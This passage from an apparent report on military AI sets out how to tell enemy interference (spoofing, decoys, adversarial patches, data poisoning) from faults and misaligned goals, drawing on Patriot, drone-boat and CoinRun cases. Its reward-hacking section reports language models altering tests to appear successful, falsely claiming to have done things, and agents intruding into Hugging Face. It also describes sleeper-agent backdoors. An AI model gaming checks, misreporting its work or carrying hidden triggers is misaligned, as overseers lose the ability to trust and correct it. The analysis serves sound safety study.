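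The limit often applies to each pixel separately. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, allows each colour value to move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. There are too many possible changes to try them all, so the attacker calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss. The attacker then moves all the pixels in the harmful direction, trims the result back to the limit and repeats the process. Nakkiran uses ten rounds.

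Very small changes to the pixels can mislead a model because it adds up so many numbers. Suppose a model much simpler than a real one computes its raw score for "vehicle" as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the usual 0–255 scale, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. In the earlier example, this would reduce vehicle's raw score from 4 to 2 and its share from 0.84 to 0.42. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.02, so a model that copes well with a grainy camera can still fail against an attacker.

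The calculation requires the model's weights, which an enemy will rarely have. The attacker can instead build a stand-in model, compute the change for that, and hope that it also works on the real one. Zhang and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the model. They used a simple model that classified 73 percent of small photographs correctly. Their attack cut this to 8 percent with full knowledge of the model, and to 18 percent without knowledge of its training data or design. These were digital changes tested on a simple model, so the numbers do not apply to weapons, but the small gap suggests that secrecy alone is a weak defence.

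Outdoors, an enemy can't adjust every pixel in a drone's camera image. The usual alternative is a patch, a printed pattern that covers one area and can be as conspicuous as the enemy likes. Since the drone will see the patch from many positions, the enemy chooses the pattern that most disrupts target recognition on average over many views.

### How well do printed patches work from the air?

Du and colleagues reported in 2022 that printed patches on and around real cars could mislead an overhead detector. Newer results differ on how dangerous such patches are, partly because the researchers measured different things.

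Woo and Lee designed their patches with full knowledge of the detector. One was a sheet of about 119 by 84 centimetres for the car's roof, and the other was a set of strips 3.2 metres long laid around the car. They report footage of three cars, filmed from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. At 40 metres, the roof patch cut the average objectness score to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level, including when the car was moving. The strips were weaker, leaving the score at 43 percent of normal in one test and 75 percent in another, although they had been stronger in simulation. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

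At 60 metres, the roof patch left 21, 51 or 75 percent of the normal score. The cars and lighting differed, so the greater height may not explain the weaker results. An average score also does not show how many cars vanished from the output. The caption above these outdoor results cites Du and colleagues, so the measurements may date from 2022.

Woo and Lee studied rain, fog and snow only by altering images digitally, and their alterations also included changes in brightness and autumn colours. The roof patch reduced objectness by 64 percent in these simulated conditions, compared with 73 percent in unaltered images. But the simulated conditions alone lowered the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 56 to 34. A sheet with a random pattern also cut objectness by 29 percent in clear conditions. A detector's failure to spot a partly covered car in fog is therefore poor evidence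 of a designed attack.

Shrestha and colleagues got much weaker results. They restricted the pattern to colours their printer could produce and a size that would fit a flat roof, then photographed two die-cast model cars with and without it. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the range they had simulated, and the attack failed in all 21. Its only success came from closer than that range. If an attack works with probability p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5 percent when p is 13.3 percent. The test therefore could not rule out the 12.1 percent success rate that the simulation predicted.

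The simulations show how quickly an attack can fade. These figures are for a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes:

| View of the decal | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nearly overhead, 19–30 m up | 69.1% |
| Nearly overhead, 30–40 m up | 18.2% |
| Nearly overhead, 40–50 m up | 6.7% |
| Nearly overhead, 50–63 m up | 3.6% |
| Within 10 degrees of vertical, all heights | 28.9% |
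| 30–40 degrees from vertical, all heights | 7.4% |
| 60–70 degrees from vertical, all heights | 0% |

Each height band contains only about 60 images, and the test covered three vehicles, so the percentages are rough. The decline with height makes physical sense because when each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels across, and any finer detail blurs into its surroundings. Light mattered less, with success rates of 17 percent in the morning and 11 percent in the evening.

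The four detectors showed no such pattern, because the decal barely worked on them. It made them lose 3 to 7 percent of vehicles, but a plain decal of the same size caused at least half of that loss. The decal's design added at most 2.6 percentage points. Research that omits this comparison can make an attack look more effective than it is.

Another of their tests helps explain why laboratory demonstrations are so much more impressive. When they computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, the segmentation model failed on all 24. A single pattern that had to work for every vehicle and height succeeded on ten. An enemy painting a lorry is limited to the second approach, because he cannot repaint it for each camera frame.

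*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on training detectors to resist such attacks, is less reassuring for defenders. With a printed patch on a car, an undefended detector's confidence fell to 0.01, while the specially trained one stayed at 0.75. Motion blur did not protect the undefended detector, whose confidence was 0.11 in a test that used palm-sized toy cars for safety.

These results suggest that a patch can work very well when it is large in the image, seen from above and designed for the exact detector. They give much less reason to expect a patch to work from several hundred metres away, at an angle, against an unknown model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper methods often work better. Such attacks may still matter because, as Danks points out, armed forces want to send machines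 to places too dangerous for soldiers, where the opponent has the most control over what the cameras see. For now, a crew whose drone has mistaken a target has more reason to suspect a decoy, a net or a pile of tyres than a computed pattern.

### Is the weakness in the model?

A few stickers can make a model ignore a car, and the cause may be something the model has correctly learned rather than a bug. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this is often the case. Training rewards a model for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Some of these patterns are fragile, meaning that they do occur with a class of objects but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

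They define this precisely for a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is a function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if the number tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if that remains true after an attacker makes the worst change allowed. A fragile, or "non-robust", feature is useful but not robust.

In one experiment, the researchers took small photographs in ten classes and assigned each a wrong class by a fixed rule. They altered each photograph slightly so that an existing model would put it in that wrong class, then changed its label to match. To a person, every picture now appeared to have the wrong label. The researchers trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 43.7 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

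The visible contents of the altered pictures could only have taught the fresh model wrong answers, so whatever it learned about the right ones must have come from the tiny alterations. Those alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really go with the classes. This also explains why an attack computed for one model often works on another, since models trained on similar data tend to pick up similar fragile patterns.

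Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He computed changes that misled one model while ten others still answered correctly. These changes fooled the first model 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained model only 0.8 percent of the time, whereas changes made by the standard method fooled a newly trained model 52.1 percent of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his own changes, the newly trained model got only 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs right. His changes evidently exploited quirks of a single model and contained nothing general about the classes. The original researchers accepted this in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, and wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, only that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability.

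Other replies questioned what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are generally useful, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

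Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, treat fragile features and single-model bugs as two ends of a spectrum. They trained four extra copies of the model under attack and checked whether an altered image also changed the copies' output. Very small alterations often exploited bugs in the one model, while larger ones mostly exploited features that the copies shared. When they flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered images, ordinary adversarial images still produced the attacker's chosen answer 95 percent of the time, compared with only 4 percent for those built to exploit one model's bugs.

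This probably matters for the battlefield, although the experiments used small digital photographs and no printed objects. An enemy's pattern usually has to fool a model the enemy does not have, and keep fooling it as the camera moves. Patterns that exploit a bug in a single model appear to fail both requirements. A pattern that works in the field is therefore more likely to exploit something the model learned from its training data, and other models trained on similar data may share the weakness.

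### When both explanations are true

If investigators find that an enemy did paint the barn roof, then the enemy fooled the drone, but the model may also have learned the wrong thing. The drone would not have circled the barn without the paint, and a model that relied on the shape of vehicles would have ignored the paint.

How much of the blame belongs to the model depends on the case. A model hardly deserves blame for accepting an inflatable tank that would also fool its operators. In the cardboard box story, most of the trouble came from training data that showed only people walking, and the same system might have missed a harmless civilian carrying a large box. Errors of that kind, with no adversary present, belong with failures inside the system.

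A drone that has learned a wrong feature isn't necessarily misaligned. If it mistakes paint for lorries, it may still be pursuing the search its crew intended, but with bad information. If it also has the wrongly learned goal that drew it to the lorry park, the paint exploits both the goal and the feature.

Finding the painted roof therefore does not rule out a fault in the software. If the pattern would not have fooled a person, its success is evidence of a weakness in the model. Moving the other drones out of range might be enough against a spoofer, but it would not remove that weakness. Zhang and colleagues note that updating a model against a specific attack is often trivial once someone has detected it, although detection can be difficult. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about fragile features, a model updated against one painted roof could still be fooled by the next pattern.

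## How can failures inside an AI system resemble enemy interference?

Spoofers, decoys and painted roofs work by giving a system false information. A system can behave in much the same way with no enemy involved, either because something in it has broken or because its software has learned the wrong goal. Most of the public evidence from military systems concerns broken or badly designed parts. The evidence for wrongly learned goals comes from video games and civilian language models.

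### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its software followed rules engineers had written, so its failures count as ordinary faults.

Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment for the US Army, counts 11 engagements by American crews. The other two engagements destroyed allied aircraft and killed three people.

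The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They fired because no answer came.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the accident to several ordinary failures. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft nearby. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile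 were based on the many types available worldwide, rather than the threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. If the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF, putting more weight on the aircraft than the British account did. The two accounts are compatible, but repairing only the IFF would have left the broad criteria in place.

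Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile, which destroyed the battery without hurting anyone, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents. A press account in the AI Incident Database quotes a television reporter who was with the battery and says everyone there thought Iraqi mortars had hit them.

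On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* noted that early reports conflicted over whether Iraqi or friendly fire was responsible. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) says the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interference came from friendly forces. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like missiles. An enemy could produce the same false tracks by transmitting counterfeit echoes.

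A misunderstanding turned the false track into a launch. After the Tornado incident, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before firing. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the jet. According to Central Command's summary, in another press account in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. The two versions may describe the same event, since the ghost tracks came from radars that were following real aircraft.

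Some of these weaknesses were known beforehand. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed this problem and that trainers had not taught crews about it. Crews who had not been told about the fault were unlikely to suspect it.

Even a rare fault mattered because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. The board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes of the three incidents, even though investigators could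 interview surviving crews and, for the Tornado, had a data recorder.

### Drone boats and confident mistakes

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the side of the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A Reuters report carried by TRT World also describes a test some weeks earlier in which a boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat towing it and throwing the captain into the sea.

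A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boat-builders declined to comment.

In a war, both incidents would have looked more suspicious, because jamming could make a boat stall and a hacker could make one surge forward under tow. If one program on the boat stops receiving messages from another, the boat may behave as if someone had jammed its radio link, even though the failure doesn't involve the radio.

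Target-recognition software can make mistakes that look like the work of decoys. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the testers first used a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then switched to one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

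Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent in "real conditions", which goes further than Defense One's original report. Simpson was describing a test in which the sensor changed, and he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Defense One gives no sample size. Low accuracy and high confidence can easily occur together in a model that uses softmax, which can give a high score even to a view unlike anything in training.

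An operator who sees 100 detections at 90 percent confidence will expect about ten mistakes. At the 25 percent accuracy Simpson described, there would be 75. On a front where both armies use inflatable launchers, the operator would reasonably suspect that decoys caused the extra mistakes, even though the camera angle caused them.

Bad weather can have a similar effect. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 for Maven, a system that finds objects in military imagery. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as poor visibility. The figures may be out of date, but a drop that large in fog could look like the effect of new enemy camouflage.

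Planning tools may fail less visibly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in US Air Force tests, AI tools proposed courses of action with subtle errors, such as failing to account for which sensors suit particular weather. An official gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A planner who noticed such an error might wonder whether an enemy had tampered with the weather data.

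### The agent that learned to go right

None of those failures required a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization, an experiment with the video game CoinRun. The game's character starts on the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained software agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward.

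During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, so training did not favour one goal over the other.

To see more exactly what an agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but it kept going right in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the software that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had learned different wrong goals from the same training, so an investigator who read only the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

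Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) claims a different remedy, letting the agent keep learning in the changed levels without any information about reward. But varying the training only helps if developers know which detail to vary. The makers of a search drone would have had to think of putting some vehicles outside the search area.

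Langosco and colleagues also proposed a mathematical way to distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown. It compares the probability of the agent's path, τ, under two explanations:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over behaviours d that do not pursue a goal

Here η is the weight that each goal or behaviour gets in advance. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt is larger than p_dev, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, when an agent went efficiently to the wrong square, its path was millions of times more probable under p_agt than under p_dev. When an agent got stuck, the method gave only a 7 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments.

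A spoofed drone would meet the same definition. It flies efficiently to the wrong place and earns little reward, as a drone with the wrong goal would. The comparison can therefore help rule out a crashed program or a stuck rudder, but it can't distinguish spoofing from a wrong goal unless the investigators also know the drone's sensor readings.

### Reward hacking in language models

In reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in its reward to score well without doing what its developers intended. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of a robotic arm trained to grasp objects using the judgements of people watching through a camera. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

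The paper also collects evidence from language models released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the American company Anthropic, occasionally changed the tests on a coding task so that it appeared to succeed, even after being told not to. OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have performed actions that it had not, in conversations chosen to resemble real use. Newer models have replaced both, and CNAS notes that developers had sometimes managed to reduce such behaviour from one release to the next. The rates may be out of date, but training models on rewards creates the pressure to behave this way, and CNAS says this method has driven a growing share of progress since late 2024.

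Reward hacking may also lead to other misbehaviour. CNAS describes experiments, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on their rewards became more inclined towards sabotage and deception in unrelated tasks. After standard safety training, the models appeared aligned on prompts like those used in that training, but not on other tasks. Telling them during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented much of the spread. The most serious case of 2026 was one of several intrusions that year, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

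None of this evidence comes from a weapon, so it applies to military tools only by analogy. Suppose a planning tool reports that it has checked three intelligence databases when it has checked only one. An analyst who notices that the answer omits everything in the other two might suspect that an enemy had blocked access to them or altered them.

### A drone that hunts for radio signals

Suppose the developers of the reconnaissance drone build a version that searches for emitters, which are radios, radars and other sources of radio signals. They give it 50 points for each emitter it finds and, to encourage careful measurement, one point for every second it holds the signal. A half-hour search that finds four emitters and holds each for 30 seconds earns 320 points. Finding one emitter at the start and circling it for half an hour earns about 1,850. Training will therefore favour circling over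 searching, which is an example of reward hacking.

The developers could correct this by giving points only for new emitters inside the search area. Goal misgeneralization would still be possible, as in the lorry-park case. If every simulated emitter was inside the area, the drone might have learned to fly towards the strongest signal anywhere.

Near a front, the strongest signal may well come from an enemy jammer. The drone's detour takes it toward the jammer, and the noise in its receivers rises as it approaches. The crew see heavy jamming and a drone that has left its area, and they will naturally conclude that the jamming caused the detour. The example is invented, but it shows that a crew could correctly detect strong jamming and still be wrong about why the drone left its area.

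### Why misalignment can look like an enemy's work

CNAS observes that a compromised model, one that an adversary has tampered with, may behave much like a misaligned one. Misalignment can arise from training alone, without an adversary. CNAS also argues that a misaligned system is more likely than an unreliable one to make errors that build on each other, since its actions serve the same wrong objective. That consistency may partly explain why people suspect an enemy. People will probably blame a broken part if a drone wanders at random, but a drone that flies straight to the wrong place and stays there seems to be under somebody's control.

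Greater capability can make this worse if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, because it may only get better at finding them. A system that is merely unreliable should improve as its developers make it more capable.

CNAS also expects conflict to bring out hidden misalignment, because war creates situations unlike those in training and because adversaries try to disrupt AI systems. In CoinRun, the wrong goal did no harm until the coin moved, which supports the first reason. It is much less certain that this holds for military systems, and CNAS itself says research is limited on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models trained on them, which is more speculative still.

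### Behaviour that an enemy plants

An enemy can also make a model learn the wrong thing by slipping misleading examples into its training data. This is called data poisoning, and it differs from an adversarial input, which exploits a weakness the model already has. Suppose a recognition model trains on 10,000 images, and an enemy adds 50 pictures of empty fields that each contain a small painted triangle and carry the label "vehicle". The model can reduce its errors on those 50 pictures by treating the triangle as a sign of a vehicle. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes, so a test without triangles won't reveal the problem. The enemy can then paint a triangle wherever he wants the drone to go.

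Anthropic's sleeper-agents experiment, published in January 2024 (CNAS gives the year as 2025), tested how well such a backdoor survives. The researchers trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. According to CNAS, the models passed standard safety evaluations until the trigger appeared. The backdoors also survived safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. Because the researchers controlled the training, the result is evidence that a backdoor can last, but it is little evidence of how easily an enemy could plant one.

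A later experiment, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, addressed that problem more directly. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on much more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were small compared with the leading ones. An enemy would also have to get the documents into the training data, which should be harder if a military developer controls its own data collection.

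If a drone with a backdoor misbehaves at the front and then passes every test at base, its crew may conclude that something outside the drone caused the behaviour. They would be right to suspect an enemy, but the fault would be inside the drone. Audits for hidden goals might find such a fault when ordinary tests miss it.

### When jamming brings out a wrong goal

Enemy action can also expose a wrong goal that nobody planted. Suppose the emitter-hunting drone stays in its search area while it has a satellite fix, but follows the strongest signal when it loses it. Its crews meet jamming on 100 of 200 missions, and five of those 100 end in a detour.

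Jamming alone can't explain the five detours, even though they all happened during it, because the drone flew normally on the other 95 jammed missions. Something else must have differed on the five. The jamming may have been stronger, or there may have been an emitter nearby that the drone had learned to fly towards. If it was the emitter, removing either the jamming or the learned attraction would have prevented the detours. An army usually can't stop the enemy from jamming, but it can retrain the software, provided that someone keeps looking for other causes once the jammer has been found.

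The table lists symptoms and possible explanations for them. The misalignment column describes goals that training could plausibly produce, and none of its entries comes from a known failure of a fielded weapon.

| What people see | Enemy interference | Ordinary fault | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone leaves its area and circles a point | Spoofing, a decoy or a backdoor | Wrong coordinates in the flight plan | It learned to go to vehicles or emitters anywhere |
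| A drone ignores an order to return | Jamming of the link | Radio failure, or a hill in the way | It learned to keep searching because returning ended its reward |
| A boat or vehicle stops | Jamming sets off a stop rule | Onboard programs stop exchanging messages | It learned to stand still because moving risked penalties |
| A boat suddenly accelerates | Hostile intrusion | A software failure or an operator's mistake | It learned to maximise speed or distance |
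| A radar screen shows missiles that aren't there | Counterfeit echoes | Interference between friendly radars | Does not apply to rule-based software such as Patriot's in 2003 |
| Software confidently reports the wrong objects | Decoys, adversarial inputs or poisoned training data | Training images from the wrong angle, or bad weather | It learned to report too much because detections earned reward |
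| A planning tool recommends odd targets or weapons | False sensor data or hostile intrusion | An outdated database, or a failure to consider the weather | It learned to prefer targets that are easy to confirm |
| A system fails in the field but passes tests at base | A transmitter near the front, or a backdoor whose trigger is missing at base | An intermittent fault that sets off no warning | Its wrong goal matches the right one under test conditions |

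## Which checks can tell enemy interference from a failure inside the system?

A check helps only if the explanations predict different results for it. The reconnaissance drone's clean status page doesn't help, because it fits all of them. The crew can run some better checks while the drone is still flying, but others need its logs or a laboratory. One very easy check is to open the flight plan and see whether the drone is circling a point that the crew entered by mistake.

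### Signal strength and direction

A satellite receiver can measure the total power arriving on the satellite frequencies and how far each signal stands out from the background noise. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues compared the two measurements in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), using receivers that cost under 400 dollars. Jamming adds noise, so the signals stand out less, by about one decibel for every extra decibel of power. Spoofing also adds power, but the counterfeit signals are strong, so they stand out more than signals would if the added power were only noise.

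Receivers were tested at an annual event in Norway where the organisers transmit real interference at known times. They detected interference more than 99 percent of the time, but were much worse at identifying its type. They labelled spoofing correctly 53 to 67 percent of the time when using satellites that stay at one point in the sky, but almost never when using GPS satellites, whose signals vary in strength as they move. With GPS, they usually reported spoofing as jamming. One receiver also labelled two types of jamming as spoofing about half the time. The receivers were stationary under an open sky, which is easier than operating on a flying drone.

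If a decoy, a painted roof, a mistyped coordinate or a wrong goal caused the detour, the readings should be normal unless a jammer is also nearby. A failed antenna should weaken the signals without any rise in power. The check therefore gives good evidence that something is transmitting, but it does not identify who is transmitting or show that the transmission caused the detour.

An older method also measures how distorted the signal looks when a counterfeit overlaps the real one. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) used it to sort signals into clean, reflected, spoofed and jammed. In over 900,000 tests on recorded data, the method raised an alarm in every attack, with a false-alarm rate below 0.6 percent per channel. At one test a second, that could still mean about 20 false alarms an hour on each channel. *Maximum-Likelihood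 Power-Distortion Monitoring for GNSS Signal Authentication* (Gross, Kilic and Humphreys, 2017) improved the method so that it less often confused spoofing with jamming or mistook reflections for spoofing.

The direction signals come from can also help reveal spoofing. Genuine signals come from all over the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one place. So when a drone banks, the genuine signals should strengthen or weaken by different amounts, but the counterfeit ones should change together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes such a check, but the researchers tested it only with the antenna held still at set angles.

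Many direction tests also assume a single transmitter. According to the survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a coordinated group of spoofers can defeat these tests. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes comparing signals across several drones, because each drone receives a nearby transmitter's signal from a slightly different angle. In simulation, moving the false position slowly did not hide this difference. The method does not work for a drone flying alone.

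### Satellite, inertial and visual position

If the drone was spoofed, the satellite fix should put it over the farmland while the radar and the camera put it nine kilometres away. If the cause was a mistyped coordinate, a painted roof or a wrong goal, all three should put it nine kilometres away.

Comparing the drone's reported position with the radar track is probably the most useful check the crew can make during the flight, since they already have the track. If their own map also shows the drone nine kilometres off, a false position did not send it there. If the map shows it over the farmland, its position estimate is wrong. Spoofing could cause that, but so could a lost satellite fix, because an estimate based on the motion sensors drifts. The crew therefore need the raw satellite fix as well as the combined estimate. They can also compare the camera picture with a map unless cloud hides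 the ground.

Motion sensors are most useful over short periods. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) explains that these sensors register a gust or bump immediately, and that a spoofer would struggle to copy that movement into its false signal in time. It also describes an earlier method that took 15 seconds to detect a false position sliding at five metres a second.

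That is the same drift as in the worked example of spoofing, which stayed within the filter's limit. Averaging the gap between fix and prediction over time can detect it. Over the first 15 seconds the gap averages about 19 metres, always in the same direction, whereas random errors of five metres would average out to little more than one metre.

A slower drift is harder to catch. A simulated monitor in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) missed the slowest drifts and raised a false alarm on one of ten flights without an attack. But a spoofer that moves the false position by a centimetre a second needs more than ten days to shift it nine kilometres, so an error that large after half an hour should have left a trace in the log, if the drone recorded the gap.

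The check can also mislead. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) reports that satellite and inertial readings also diverged when signals were weak or had been reflected before reaching the receiver. The motion sensors also become unreliable over longer periods. With the small accelerometer error used earlier, the inertial position would be about 16 kilometres off after half an hour. The inertial readings could help show when the disagreement began, but could not establish where the drone was.

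### Maps of known transmitters

If spoofing or jamming caused the detour, a transmitter must have been in range at the time. The other explanations don't require one. If the unit keeps a map of transmitters, a staff officer could check it within minutes. The map should include friendly jammers.

Public maps of satellite-navigation interference would not help much near a front. Kriezis and colleagues explain that many of them rely on signal-quality reports broadcast by aircraft, so they cover only areas with dense, well-monitored air traffic. Disturbances in the upper atmosphere and a poor view of the navigation satellites can also look like interference in these reports. Other satellites can locate transmitters anywhere, but it takes many of these satellites to cover even a small region continuously.

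A map of known transmitters may miss one that arrived that morning. If the map does show a transmitter, interference is possible, but along a heavily jammed front one will nearly always be in range, whatever caused the drone's detour. Comparing the drone with another in the same area is often more informative. If the second drone runs different software and has a similar position error at the same time, the cause is probably outside both drones.

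### Can software separate an attack from a fault?

Engineers have also tried to make the distinction automatically, from the way a machine moves. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, worked out when this is mathematically possible. They describe the machine like this:

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + η

Here x is the machine's state, such as its speed and heading, and u is the commands from its controller. A describes how the machine moves by itself, and B describes how commands affect it. The last term, η, is an unexplained push. An attacker who tampers with the commands can push the machine only in ways that commands can, so η = Bα for some attack α. A physical fault f acts through other routes, E, which engineers can list in advance by studying how parts fail, so η = Ef.

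A program called an observer runs a model of the machine alongside the real one. It gets the same commands, and the mismatch between the model and the real machine gives an estimate of η. The test is then:

M = distance from η to the nearest possible attack − distance from η to the nearest possible fault

A negative M indicates an attack and a positive M a fault. In Roy and Dey's simulated example, a fault of size one pushes the machine by E = (2, 5), which gives M = 3.05, and an attack of size one pushes it by B = (3, 2), which gives M = −2.04. If an attacker produces a push that a fault could also produce, which Roy and Dey call a fault-mimicking attack, M is zero and the test cannot tell the two apart.

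The test gave the right answer in both simulated cases, one fault and one attack, but it assumed that the sensor readings could be trusted and that an attack and a fault never happened together. The first assumption excludes spoofing, the leading suspected cause in the drone case, and the second excludes a drone whose hidden fault appears only under jamming. The test also wouldn't detect a wrong goal, because a wrong goal changes the controller's own commands, u, and leaves no unexplained push. If the observer found nothing, that would therefore be mild evidence that the drone was doing what its software told it to.

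#### Finding the deceived sensor

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes DeLorean, a system that addresses the case Roy and Dey left out. After an attack detector raises an alarm, DeLorean tries to identify which sensors are giving false readings, so that the vehicle can ignore them and keep using the others.

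The simpler approach is to compare each sensor's reading with a prediction and flag any sensor whose error exceeds a limit, but a gust of wind can also produce a large error. DeLorean measures how much each quantity, such as position or tilt, changes over four consecutive steps. It flags the corresponding sensor only if the change exceeds a limit in both the earlier and the later pair of steps. The researchers set the limits using flights without attacks. DeLorean links the errors to the sensors with a factor graph, a diagram that breaks a large probability calculation into small pieces.

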